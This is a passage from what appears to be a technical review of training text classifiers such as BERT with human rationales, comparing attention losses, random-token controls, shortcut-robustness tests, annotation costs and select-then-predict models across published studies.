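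The short search for training settings may have chosen poor learning rates for the unsupervised model, and better tuning might close much of its gap to the supervised models. For BERT with 500 film reviews and no attention loss, the search chose a learning rate of 0.0001, the highest value allowed, and F1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds. The same rate with 200 SST sentences gave an F1 of 0.37, close to the score of a model that gives every text the same label. With the same 200 sentences for training, four of the five attention losses scored between 0.84 and 0.89 with either target. With 100 SST sentences, the search chose a rate of 0.0000001, which is too low for BERT to learn much in 35 steps.

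### Spreading attention evenly

An attention loss can also do without a target altogether. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted to stop hate speech classifiers from reacting to words such as "woman" without having to list those words. Their loss rewards every token, in every layer, for spreading its attention widely:

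$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}, \qquad H^{\ell} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a^{\ell}_{ij}\ln a^{\ell}_{ij}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $a^{\ell}_{ij}$ comes from averaging the attention over heads and applying a second softmax, which flattens the weights a good deal. With 20 tokens, the resulting entropy is 3.00 when attention is even and still 2.95 when one token gets all the attention.

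On English tweets about women, the loss made BERT better at separating hateful from harmless test sentences that mention a given identity term, raising AUC from 71.0 to 80.1. F1 for the hateful class on real tweets barely changed (70.2 to 70.8). On a second English dataset, F1 rose from 70.1 to 91.9, but 88% of those tweets are hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would score about 94. The AUC results, which measure bias, are more convincing than the F1 results, and the loss achieved them without human rationales.

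Herrewijnen and colleagues used a narrower version, which covers only the attention from CLS in the last layer, and it performed about as well as training without it. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their loss may have worked in reverse. A loss that rewards even attention is the entropy with a minus sign, so it is negative. To balance it against the classification loss, they multiply it by the ratio of the two starting losses. That ratio is also negative, so the weighted loss is positive. If the code follows the formula, minimizing the weighted loss makes attention more concentrated. In several settings the ratio also rounds to zero, which may be why some of the entropy results match the unsupervised ones exactly.

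### Where random targets don't help

Stacey and colleagues got a different result for natural language inference, where human rationales did better than shuffled ones. They shuffled the target weights within the premise and within the hypothesis, then trained BERT as before. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.50%, below the unsupervised model's 89.77%. It fell from 79.36% to 78.84% on SNLI-hard and by about one point on both MNLI sets. Human explanations had raised SNLI accuracy by 0.40 points over the unsupervised model. That gain therefore combines a drop of 0.27 points from adding an attention loss with an increase of 0.67 points from the content of the explanations.

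Shuffling within each sentence leaves the total target weight on the premise unchanged. The shuffled model was therefore trained to put as much attention on the premise as the supervised one, but it still did worse. So the benefit of the human explanations must depend at least partly on which words get the weight, not only on moving attention to the premise.

Training size is the most obvious reason for the disagreement with Herrewijnen and colleagues. With 550,152 sentence pairs, BERT has much less need of protection from overfitting, so a pointless second objective mostly gets in the way. An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained student models to imitate a teacher model on IMDb reviews, with an attention loss towards 10% of the tokens in each review:

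| Tokens in the target | Agreement with teacher, 1,000 reviews | Agreement with teacher, 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Those the teacher attended to most | 93.9% | 95.2% |

At 1,000 reviews, informative tokens clearly helped BERT, but random tokens did not. In a separate test with human rationales, Pruthi and colleagues found that the more marks they removed, the worse the student performed (a correlation of −0.72). Both of these papers had used a version of the random-token baseline before Herrewijnen and colleagues described it as unexplored.

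Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because random scores helped in visual question answering, where the training set was large. However, many kinds of constraint help on the test used there.

The targets also differ in strength. Stacey and colleagues put all the target weight on the chosen tokens and supervised three heads separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues used a softmax target, which puts only 16% of the weight on the chosen tokens in a typical film review, and applied it to the average of 12 heads. BERT can nearly satisfy such a target while attending to almost anything, so a bad choice of tokens does little damage. The student models had a sharp target like that of Stacey and colleagues, and random tokens didn't help them either.

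The control in the inference experiment may have had another disadvantage. Stacey and colleagues chose the three heads because supervising them with human explanations worked well, and they don't mention choosing new heads for the shuffled target.

The task probably matters too, as it did for Kamp and colleagues. A film review expresses its sentiment in many places, and by the last layer the vectors at unmarked words also contain some of that information. Natural language inference often depends on one pair of words, such as "sits" and "laying", and a target that favors other words may make it harder for the model to compare them. No one appears to have varied training size, target and task separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

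### A shortcut in the punctuation

Herrewijnen and colleagues altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews to test human rationales against a strong shortcut. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in the altered negative ones.

They tested the models on reviews with the same link between punctuation and label, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the link reversed. A model that relies only on punctuation should score near 1 on the first test and near 0 on the last. The random target never included exclamation or question marks, so steering attention away from the shortcut can't by itself explain any advantage of human rationales over random tokens.

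With 75% of the training reviews altered, every BERT model scored 1.00 when the link was intact. Without an attention loss, F1 was 0.55 on unaltered reviews and 0.00 on reversed ones. The entropy loss gave 0.57 and 0.00. The other losses gave these results:

| Loss | Unaltered, human | Unaltered, random | Reversed, human | Reversed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
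| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On unaltered reviews, human rationales did much better than random tokens with three of the losses and slightly better with attention mass. With squared error, training on random tokens scored about the same as training without the loss, so almost the entire gain came from the human rationales. With the order loss, random tokens helped just as much as human rationales.

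Human rationales did better than random tokens only when the shortcut was strong. When half of the reviews were altered, F1 on unaltered reviews, averaged over the five losses, was 0.83 with human rationales and 0.79 with random tokens, compared with 0.83 when none of the losses was used. When a quarter were altered, all three scores were between 0.88 and 0.89.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that human rationales reduce a model's sensitivity to the shortcut. For BERT, the results on reversed reviews support a narrower claim. An F1 of 0.01 means BERT got almost every review wrong, so it still relied on the punctuation whenever the punctuation pointed to a label. The rationales seem to have taught it to recognise sentiment as well, but this helped only when the punctuation gave no clear signal. Even with a quarter of the training reviews altered, BERT's best F1 on reversed reviews was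 0.27, with human rationales and squared error. It was 0.09 with random tokens and 0.07 without the added loss.

A stronger loss may have a larger effect. With half of the reviews altered, raising $\lambda$ improved results on reversed reviews for models trained on human rationales.

DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut. With 75% of the reviews altered, it scored 0.88 on unaltered reviews without any attention loss, so it had little room to improve. On reversed reviews, an attention loss using absolute error raised its F1 from 0.05 to 0.37 with human rationales and to 0.20 with random tokens.

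It is hard to know how much these results would vary with new seeds. For models trained on human rationales, the paper reports the same standard deviations at all three shortcut strengths, which is very unlikely to be right. Several losses give similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, although they all use the same reviews.

### Why SHAP missed the change

SHAP scores barely reflected the change in these models. When 75% of the reviews were altered, supervising BERT with human rationales and a squared-error loss raised its F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. The plausibility AUC of its attention rose from 0.49 to 0.69, but the plausibility AUC of its SHAP scores rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

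SHAP's attributions may have been accurate. The reversed reviews show that BERT still relied on the punctuation when it could. If the explained reviews contained the shortcut, an accurate attribution would give most of the credit to punctuation marks both with and without supervision. The paper doesn't specify which of the three test sets it used for SHAP.

The AUC is also an insensitive measure for long texts. A typical film review here has 33 marked tokens and 456 unmarked ones. Suppose 25 of the unmarked tokens are punctuation marks, and supervision moves them from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Each marked token then outranks 25 more unmarked tokens, so the AUC rises by only 0.05, even though the model has entirely stopped using the shortcut.

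Accuracy also affects the SHAP scores, because Herrewijnen and colleagues computed them for the label the model predicted. When a model wrongly calls a review negative, a marked phrase such as "truly superb" counts against that label and falls to the bottom of the ranking. This may be why more accurate models tended to have more plausible SHAP explanations, regardless of how they were trained.

These points apply less to ordinary short texts. With the full SST training set, human rationales raised the AUC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the loss. The AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 to between 0.60 and 0.62 with human rationales, and to 0.61 or 0.62 with random tokens. There was no planted shortcut that could have hidden a change, and F1 rose by only 0.02 or 0.03. These results agree with what Ferreira and colleagues found on the same dataset with other attribution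 methods. The simplest explanation is that the supervision hardly changed what BERT based its decisions on.

The change in behaviour with the planted shortcut is too large to dismiss. Computing SHAP separately on altered and unaltered reviews would test whether BERT uses the marked words only when the punctuation is uninformative. Deleting those words from the unaltered reviews would test the same thing without using an attribution method.

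## Accuracy and data efficiency on familiar data

Labelling more texts can often improve a classifier that will only be used on texts like its training data. In this setting, human rationales are worth collecting only if they improve accuracy more than spending the same annotation time on extra labels would.

### Film reviews, from linear classifiers to BERT

Zaidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and required the classifier to be less sure of the label for the copy:

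$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})$$

Here $x_i$ lists the words in review $i$, $v_{ij}$ is the copy without phrase $j$, $w$ holds the classifier's weights, and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The number $\mu$ sets how much less confident the classifier must be without the phrase, and $\xi_{ij}$ allows violations of the rule at a penalty. The left side is roughly the total weight of the phrase's words, so the rule directly constrains the classifier's decision, and there is no separate explanation that training could change instead. The method was more accurate than training on labels alone.

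Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, brought rationales to neural networks by weighting each sentence by its predicted probability of being a rationale. The supervised network that Strout and colleagues tested on film reviews uses this design. It classified only three more of the 200 test reviews correctly than the unsupervised network. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, trained a model to turn rationales into attention weights on topics with many labelled examples, then applied it to topics with few. They reported that errors fell by more than 15% on average.

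In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on 600 to 1,200 of the film reviews. One method used an attention loss, and another gave BERT a second task of predicting which words annotators had marked. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Labels and attention loss | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
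| Labels and predicting the marked words | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Gain from the attention loss (points) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

With the attention loss, 600 reviews with rationales gave about the same accuracy as 1,200 without them (81.5% against 81.1%). At this size, marking the reasons in a review helped about as much as labelling another review. It also took about as long, since three of Zaidan's four annotators needed roughly twice the time when they marked reasons as well as labels. The case for rationales is stronger when there are no more texts to label. Part of the gain may come from the loss rather than the marks, since Herrewijnen and colleagues got most of the benefit on small samples of these reviews with random tokens in place of the marked ones.

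For question answering, Pruthi and colleagues used annotations that pair a phrase in the question with a phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing, such as "mabel" and "Mabel Pines". Simple 0-or-1 marks would lose the pairing, so they also tried a loss that rewards attention from one phrase to the other:

$$-\lambda\log\left(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k}\alpha[\phi_k\to\pi_k]\right)$$

Here $|e|$ is the number of pairs, and $\alpha[\phi_k\to\pi_k]$ is the average last-layer attention from question phrase $\phi_k$ to passage phrase $\pi_k$.

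Other work suggests that rationales help when labels are scarce. *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification* (Wang, Sharma and Bilgic, 2022) adds ranking losses based on rationales and reports significant improvements on three datasets with limited training data. *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection* (Jayaram and Allaway, 2021) reports a more modest result, using rationales for only a small fraction of its training texts. Its attention loss made the explanations more like human ones without reducing accuracy.

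### Why the gain shrinks as labels accumulate

A classifier trained on labels learns which words matter by seeing them repeatedly. Suppose a word appears in 2% of reviews, and 70% of those reviews are positive. A set of 100 reviews contains the word about twice, which is too few to tell 70% from an even split. A set of 1,600 contains it about 32 times, and the standard error of the observed share is about 9 points, so the 20-point difference from an even split is large enough to notice. A single highlight could have identified the word from the start, but with 1,600 reviews the labels provide much the same information.

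BERT needs fewer repetitions because its pretraining has already taught it a lot about how words are related. When Herrewijnen and colleagues trained it on 1,472 film reviews, human rationales raised its average F1 only from 0.92 to 0.93.

Under the regularisation account, the gain should also shrink as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to memorise and leaves less overfitting to prevent. A shrinking gain is therefore no evidence that the content of the rationales caused it.

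More labels from the same source don't correct a model's reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the new labels too. A rationale can therefore still help on unfamiliar data after it has stopped helping on familiar data. Kamp and colleagues point out that it can even lower accuracy on familiar data if it steers the model away from a shortcut that was producing correct answers.

Some gain can remain even with a large training set. Stacey and colleagues still gained 0.40 points on SNLI after training on about 550,000 sentence pairs, though that is a small improvement for half a million explanations.

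### What an hour of annotation buys

Joshi and colleagues tried to compare the value of labels and rationales directly. They timed 178 crowd workers on 200 SST snippets, with three workers per snippet. On average, a label took 141 seconds, a rationale for an already labelled snippet took 110 seconds, and both together took 263 seconds. Doing both took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, close to the ratio Zaidan and colleagues found.

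Joshi and colleagues simulated 24 and 48 hours of annotation. They used the average annotation times to work out how many labels or rationales annotators could produce in that time, and sampled that many from SST. They started with 1,000 labelled snippets and either added newly labelled ones or added rationales to the existing ones. The loss was the absolute error on input-times-gradient attributions. The table shows accuracy on the SST development set and on IMDb reviews, averaged over three seeds.

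| Extra time | New labels | Rationales | SST, more labels | SST, rationales | IMDb, more labels | IMDb, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 5 | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 16 | 90.9% | 91.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| 5 hours | 128 | 163 | 91.6% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| 24 hours | 615 | 783 | 92.4% | 91.2% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
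| 48 hours | 1,229 | 1,556 | 92.7% | 91.2% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

They conclude that 30 minutes of rationales performed about as well, on average, as 24 hours of labels, but this does not hold on familiar data. On SST, 24 hours of labelling raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while 30 minutes of rationales raised it by 0.2, which is about the spread between seeds.

On IMDb, the two budgets do match, at 87.8% and 87.6%, but neither beat the model with no extra annotation, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels a rationale is worth. The results are also very noisy. Adding four labels to a thousand appears to lower accuracy on IMDb by almost three points, and on SST, five rationales did better than 163.

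The 48-hour budget in the last row is enough time for 1,556 rationales, but the initial set has only 1,000 snippets to mark. The scores for 24 and 48 hours of rationales are identical, including their standard deviations, so they may come from the same runs.

The annotation times are also doubtful, since more than two minutes per label is a long time to decide whether a snippet of about 19 words is positive. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 cents for a label and 30 cents for a rationale, and state that everyone earned at least $16 an hour. At that rate, a label should take at most 56 seconds and a rationale at most 68, which would make rationales slower than labels. The study does support the weaker claim that adding rationales to already labeled texts can cost about as much as collecting new labels.

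### How many texts need rationales

Joshi and colleagues also used the same loss with rationales for only part of the full SST training set. They chose these texts at random or with one of four rules based on a model trained without rationales. The best rule picked texts in which even the highest attribution scores were low. At least a third of the texts in each training batch had rationales.

| Share of texts with rationales | How they were chosen | SST accuracy | Film review accuracy |
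|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.2% | 89.8% |
| 5% | Random | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| 5% | Low attribution scores | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| 15% | Random | 94.5% | 86.2% |
| 15% | Low attribution scores | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| 50% | Random | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| 50% | Low attribution scores | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 100% | – | 94.1% | 95.5% |

On SST, the number of rationales made almost no difference. On the unfamiliar film reviews, about 350 well-chosen rationales did as well as the full set of nearly 7,000. But with random selection, accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the share of rationales grew, and the unsupervised models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between seeds, so the ranking of the selection rules could easily change in a larger experiment.

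Marking rationales in poorly chosen texts can lower accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues marked rationales in the half of the training set on which the unsupervised model was least confident, SST accuracy fell to 87.1%. Some of these texts may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would make their rationales poor guides too.

### Results with full training sets

Joshi and colleagues reported no significant gain on familiar data, but their e-SNLI figures suggest there was one. Their one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the order loss on input times gradient. This was the best of 18 combinations, though, and the unsupervised model was unusually weak. In their experiments on named entity recognition, in which the model labels each word that belongs to a name, the best loss raised accuracy on familiar news text from 77.2% to 78.3%, while binary cross-entropy lowered it to 64.5%.

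Kamp and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, with four models and 14 versions of classification tasks from six datasets. Thirteen of these versions test on familiar data. For each model, the table counts the versions in which attention supervision changed average F1. A change counts if the ratio of F1 with supervision to F1 without it, rounded to two decimals, differs from 1.00. A gain counts as consistent if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above no change.

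| Model | Gain | No change | Loss | Consistent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Supervision helped in 27 of the 56 cases, but only 10 of the gains were consistent. Even that count is uncertain because each confidence interval comes from resampling just three runs.

Most of the gains were also small. BERT's largest was the factor of 1.14 in argument mining on new topics, and its gains on familiar data never exceeded a factor of 1.03. ModernBERT had the largest gain, a factor of 1.22 on HateXplain, but its F1 rose from an unusually low 0.50 to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without rationales. Since Kamp and colleagues mostly kept default settings, better tuning alone might have achieved the same improvement.

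In eight of the 14 versions, the rationales are as good as they can be. The model has to decide whether a sentence contains, for instance, a person's name or an adverb phrase, and the marked words are that name or phrase. Yet using these rationales changed BERT's F1 by a factor of only 0.99 to 1.03. BERT had apparently already learned what to look for from the 9,000 to 14,000 labelled sentences, so a rationale can be good and still not improve F1.

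### Why sufficient rationales need not be useful

The most useful rationales would seem to be those that justify the label on their own. Kamp and colleagues tested this with the sufficiency score, which they rename contextual impact because it measures how much the probability of the correct label changes when the unmarked words are removed. A low value should indicate an informative rationale, and therefore a larger gain from supervision.

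Across the datasets, the correlation between contextual impact and gain was −0.49 for BERT. This is the expected direction, but with only six data points the p-value was 0.33. The other models had weak correlations or none. Sufficiency therefore did not reliably predict which datasets would benefit, although six points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Individual texts showed the opposite pattern. Overall, models were more accurate on the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact than on the tenth with the lowest, but the gap varied widely. It was 62 points for the supervised BERT in argument mining on new topics. On the two tasks examined for each of the other models, it was only 9 and 4 points for the supervised Pythia, and 1 and −7 points for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues take high impact to mean that the context supports the rationale and doesn't interfere with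 it.

For the unsupervised model, part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If the correct label gets a probability of 0.95 from the full text and 0.40 from the rationale alone, the impact is 0.55. An impact above 0.5 requires a full-text probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct in a two-way task. An impact below −0.5 requires a full-text probability below 0.5, which makes the prediction wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed exactly these thresholds in BERT, but the thresholds would appear regardless of the quality of the rationales.

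There is also a simpler reason to doubt that sufficiency predicts usefulness. If a model trained without rationales can predict the label from the marked words alone, it has already learned how those words relate to the label, and marking them adds little. A rationale is more useful when the model would otherwise overlook the marked words or rely on others, and sufficiency doesn't measure whether it would.

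The same scores provide a small test of whether supervision made the models depend more on the marked words and less on their context. If it did, contextual impact should move towards zero. With supervision, its average distance from zero across the tasks stayed at 0.10 for BERT and rose from 0.04 to 0.05 for Pythia. These averages show no general shift towards the marked words, though opposite changes in different tasks could have cancelled out.

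### Choosing which marks to learn from

Some human rationales may be better left out of training. In *What to Learn, and How* (2021), Carton, Kanoria and Tan point out that rationales vary in how much usable information they contain, and that some mislead the model. They also found that the model that reproduces human rationales most accurately isn't necessarily the most accurate classifier. One remedy is selective supervision, which applies the rationale loss only where the human rationale helps the model predict the label.

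Their model first selects words, then classifies the text from those words alone. Missing a marked word hurts this model more than selecting an extra one. If it selects "good" but misses "not", the classifier can't recover the negation, but it can easily ignore an unnecessary "film". Their methods raised accuracy by 3% on MultiRC but only 0.4% on e-SNLI. With an attention loss, the classifier can still use the whole text, so an incomplete rationale may do less damage and selective supervision may help less.

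When several people mark a text, training can use every word that anyone marked (the union) or only the words that everyone marked (the intersection). Kamp and colleagues compared the two on HateXplain and concluded that the union works better, because words that only some annotators marked can still be informative. The table shows F1 before and after supervision. Each final score is the starting score multiplied by the reported ratio.

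| Model | Union: before → after | Union: ratio | Intersection: before → after | Intersection: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.660 → 0.667 | 1.01 | 0.673 → 0.666 | 0.99 |
| Pythia | 0.582 → 0.623 | 1.07 | 0.621 → 0.640 | 1.03 |
| ModernBERT | 0.499 → 0.609 | 1.22 | 0.547 → 0.624 | 1.14 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 → 0.553 | 1.02 | 0.541 → 0.552 | 1.02 |

The union has better ratios than the intersection, but not better final scores. Pythia and ModernBERT scored higher with the intersection, and the other two models scored about the same with either. The union's ratios look better because its unsupervised models usually had lower scores. Those models were trained without rationales, so the choice between union and intersection shouldn't have affected them, and the differences between their scores are probably noise.

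*Disagreeing Rationales*, from May 2026, compares marks in the attention loss that Eilertsen and colleagues developed. It uses BERT on HateXplain and BERTimbau on Brazilian Portuguese comments, with a single seed:

| Marks used in training | Accuracy, HateXplain | Accuracy, Portuguese comments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 90.4% |
| Union | 67.4% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens | 65.9% | 90.4% |

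The union did worse than a majority vote on both datasets, though the gap on the Portuguese comments is only about five comments out of 700. Random tokens did worst on HateXplain but tied with the majority vote on the Portuguese comments. The experiment has no model without rationales, so it can't show whether any of these marks improved accuracy.

*Disagreeing Rationales* also measures how far the models' probabilities are from the spread of the annotators' votes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. On HateXplain, the divergence was 0.180 with majority marks and 0.124 with the union. Random tokens lowered it almost as much, to 0.131, so the result is weak evidence that including every annotator's marks helps a model reflect their disagreement about the label. Training on graded marks, which preserve how many annotators chose each word, lowered the divergence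 to about 0.12, but the labels in those runs were graded too, so the improvement may have come from the labels alone.

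## Explanations as training targets, model inputs or priors

An attention loss is only one way to train on human explanations. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts the methods by how they use the explanation. It can be a target the model learns to predict, an input that helps it predict the label, or a prior, meaning information that favours some versions of the model over others.

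### Formal definitions

Training selects the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given the texts $X$ and their labels $Y$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\, p(\theta \mid X, Y), \qquad p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the target, $X$ is the input and $p(\theta)$ is the prior. An explanation used as a target becomes part of $Y$. One used as an input becomes part of $X$, or a hidden variable $Z$ if the model has to find or generate it for each new text:

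$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto \int p(Y \mid Z, X, \theta)\, p(Z \mid X)\, p(\theta)\, dZ$$

Using explanations as a prior requires specifying an interpretation function $\mathcal{I}$ that turns a set of explanations $\{e\}$ into a preference over parameters, $p(\theta \mid \{e\}) = \mathcal{I}(\{e\})$.

Attention losses and attribution penalties are priors in this sense. If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the summed cross-entropy, minimising $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$ is the same as maximising

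$$p(Y \mid X, \theta)\; e^{-\lambda L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)}$$

The second factor favours parameters that produce the desired attention or attributions. It isn't strictly a prior, because it also depends on the training texts, but Hase and Bansal use the word broadly. They place Zaidan and colleagues' constraints and Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty in this group. Rationale supervision can also go wrong in the interpretation function. An annotator marks a word because it justifies the label, and the attention loss trains the top layer to attend to that position, which may not capture what the annotator meant.

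The same information can sometimes serve in more than one role. Hase and Bansal illustrate this with a regression that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$ plus noise. Suppose the only data point is (1, 1), the prior for $\theta$ is centred on 0, and both variances are 1. The best estimate of $\theta$ is 0.5. A teacher who wants the estimate to be 1 can either add the data point (1, 2), which is a new target, or move the centre of the prior to 1.

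### One highlight in three roles

Suppose an annotator highlights "truly superb" in the positive review "a truly superb film". If the highlight is used as a training target, the model learns to predict 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four words as well as the label "positive". If it is used as an input, it determines what the classifier receives, for instance only "truly superb". New reviews have no highlights, so another part of the model has to choose the words. If the highlight is used as a prior, the model's attention over the four words is trained towards (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

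The table shows what each method would guarantee if training succeeded perfectly, and how an unmarked word could still affect the label.

| Role | Method | Guarantee | Remaining influence of unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict the label and the marks together | The model can identify the marked words | Unrestricted |
| Input | Classify from selected words only | The classifier receives only the selected words | Through the choice of words |
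| Prior | Attention loss | The supervised attention weights match the marks | Through contextualised representations, other heads and residual connections |
| Prior | Gradient penalty | The output is insensitive to tiny changes in unmarked words | Through larger changes, such as deleting a word |

### When retrieved explanations helped

Hase and Bansal consider inputs the most promising role, but people can't explain every new text, and a human explanation often gives the label away. Their model therefore retrieves explanations that people wrote for the training texts:

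$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)$$

A retriever estimates how relevant each stored explanation $e$ is to the text $x$. RoBERTa then makes predictions from the text and the most relevant explanations, and the formula averages these predictions. During training, the model never receives a text's own explanation.

They first tested this on an artificial task in which each input is a sequence of 20 numbers. The first number, the index, stands for two pairs of numbers, and the second, the indicator, determines which pair to count. For example, index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the indicator is 1, the label is 1 when the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation consists of the index and its four numbers. Each of the 500 indexes appears in ten training sequences.

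Without explanations, RoBERTa got about 62% of the test sequences right, and with ten times as much training data it got 87%. With retrieved explanations and the original 5,000 sequences, it got more than 98%. From this and related experiments, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for success:

1. The explanation makes it easier to work out something useful that is hard to infer from the text alone.
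2. An easily computed feature, such as the index, links new texts to the right explanations.
3. Explanations of some texts are relevant to others.
4. The classifier already knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts training.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

When they removed the index from the sequences, for instance, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

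In one experiment relevant to reliance, they changed the training data so that both pairs always pointed to the same label, which made the irrelevant pair a perfect shortcut. In the test data, the pairs agreed only half the time. Even with a retriever that always found the right explanation, accuracy was only about 75%, which is what a model would get by answering 1 whenever either pair favoured 1. Explanations that listed only the relevant pair didn't help. The classifier still received the whole sequence, and nothing in the classification loss favoured the relevant pair over the other.

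On real data, retrieval made no clear difference. With all 549,367 training pairs from e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.06% without explanations and 91.41% with them, and the 95% margin of error on the difference was 0.79 points. Retrieval also gave no significant gain with smaller training sets, or on two datasets about the relations between things named in a sentence. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of the six conditions fails on these datasets, but can't tell which.

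Explanations may still help on e-SNLI, since the 0.40-point gain that Stacey and colleagues got from attention supervision would also have fallen within this result's margin of error. The form of the explanations may matter too, because these were written sentences rather than highlights. Kamp and colleagues credit a 2022 version of the paper with finding that highlights improved a retrieval model more than free text did.

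### Learning to predict the explanation

*e-SNLI* used written explanations as training targets. A recurrent network encoded each sentence pair as one vector, and a classifier predicted the label from it. A decoder then generated an explanation from the same vector and the predicted label. Accuracy was 83.96% with this extra task and 84.01% without it.

The explanations were often wrong even when the label was right. In a manual check of correctly labelled pairs, 34.7% of the explanations were correct on SNLI and only 1.9% on MNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic. The network still labelled 57.2% of the MNLI pairs correctly, about the same as without explanations (57.0%), so correct labels evidently didn't depend on correct explanations.

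Generating the explanation before the label connects the two more strongly. In another version, one network wrote the explanation and a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 81.7%, but 64.3% of the checked explanations were correct. *e-SNLI* argues that this result justifies more trust that correct labels have the right reasons behind them.

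That trust is only partly justified, because the wording of these explanations usually reveals the label. A classifier given only the human explanations was right 96.8% of the time. For example, "just because … doesn't mean …" suggests a neutral pair. The first network could therefore predict the label from a shortcut and write a sentence of the matching type, which can lead to the right label even if the explanation is wrong. Shortcuts are much less useful for writing a correct explanation. A network given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

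Predicting highlighted words has the same weakness as predicting an explanation after the label. The label and highlight predictions share BERT's vectors, but each has its own weights and can use different information in them. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, predicting highlights helped BERT less than an attention loss did. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a similar design for large language models that combines separate losses for each text's label and rationale.

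### Passing on only the selected words

A select-then-predict model restricts what the classifier can use. A selector $R$ chooses which tokens or sentences to keep, and the classifier $C$ receives nothing else:

$$z = R(x), \qquad \hat{y} = C(z \odot x)$$

The mask $z$ is 1 for the parts of the text to keep and 0 for the rest. If the classifier is a separate network, it computes its vectors from the kept parts alone. The vector at "hate" then can't contain information about a discarded question mark, though it can in a model with an attention loss.

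The selector still has access to the whole text. Suppose a review calls the acting "superb" and the plot "dull". A selector that has learned the question-mark shortcut could pass only "dull" to the classifier whenever the review ends in a question mark. The question mark would then determine the label without ever reaching the classifier.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether selection protects a model from misleading text. They added to each test example a sentence that resembled the evidence but left the correct answer unchanged. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". The table gives accuracy before and after this change, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and SQuAD is a question-answering dataset in which the sentence containing the answer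 serves as the rationale.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| BERT that also predicts the rationale | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Select-then-predict | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Select-then-predict, trained on rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

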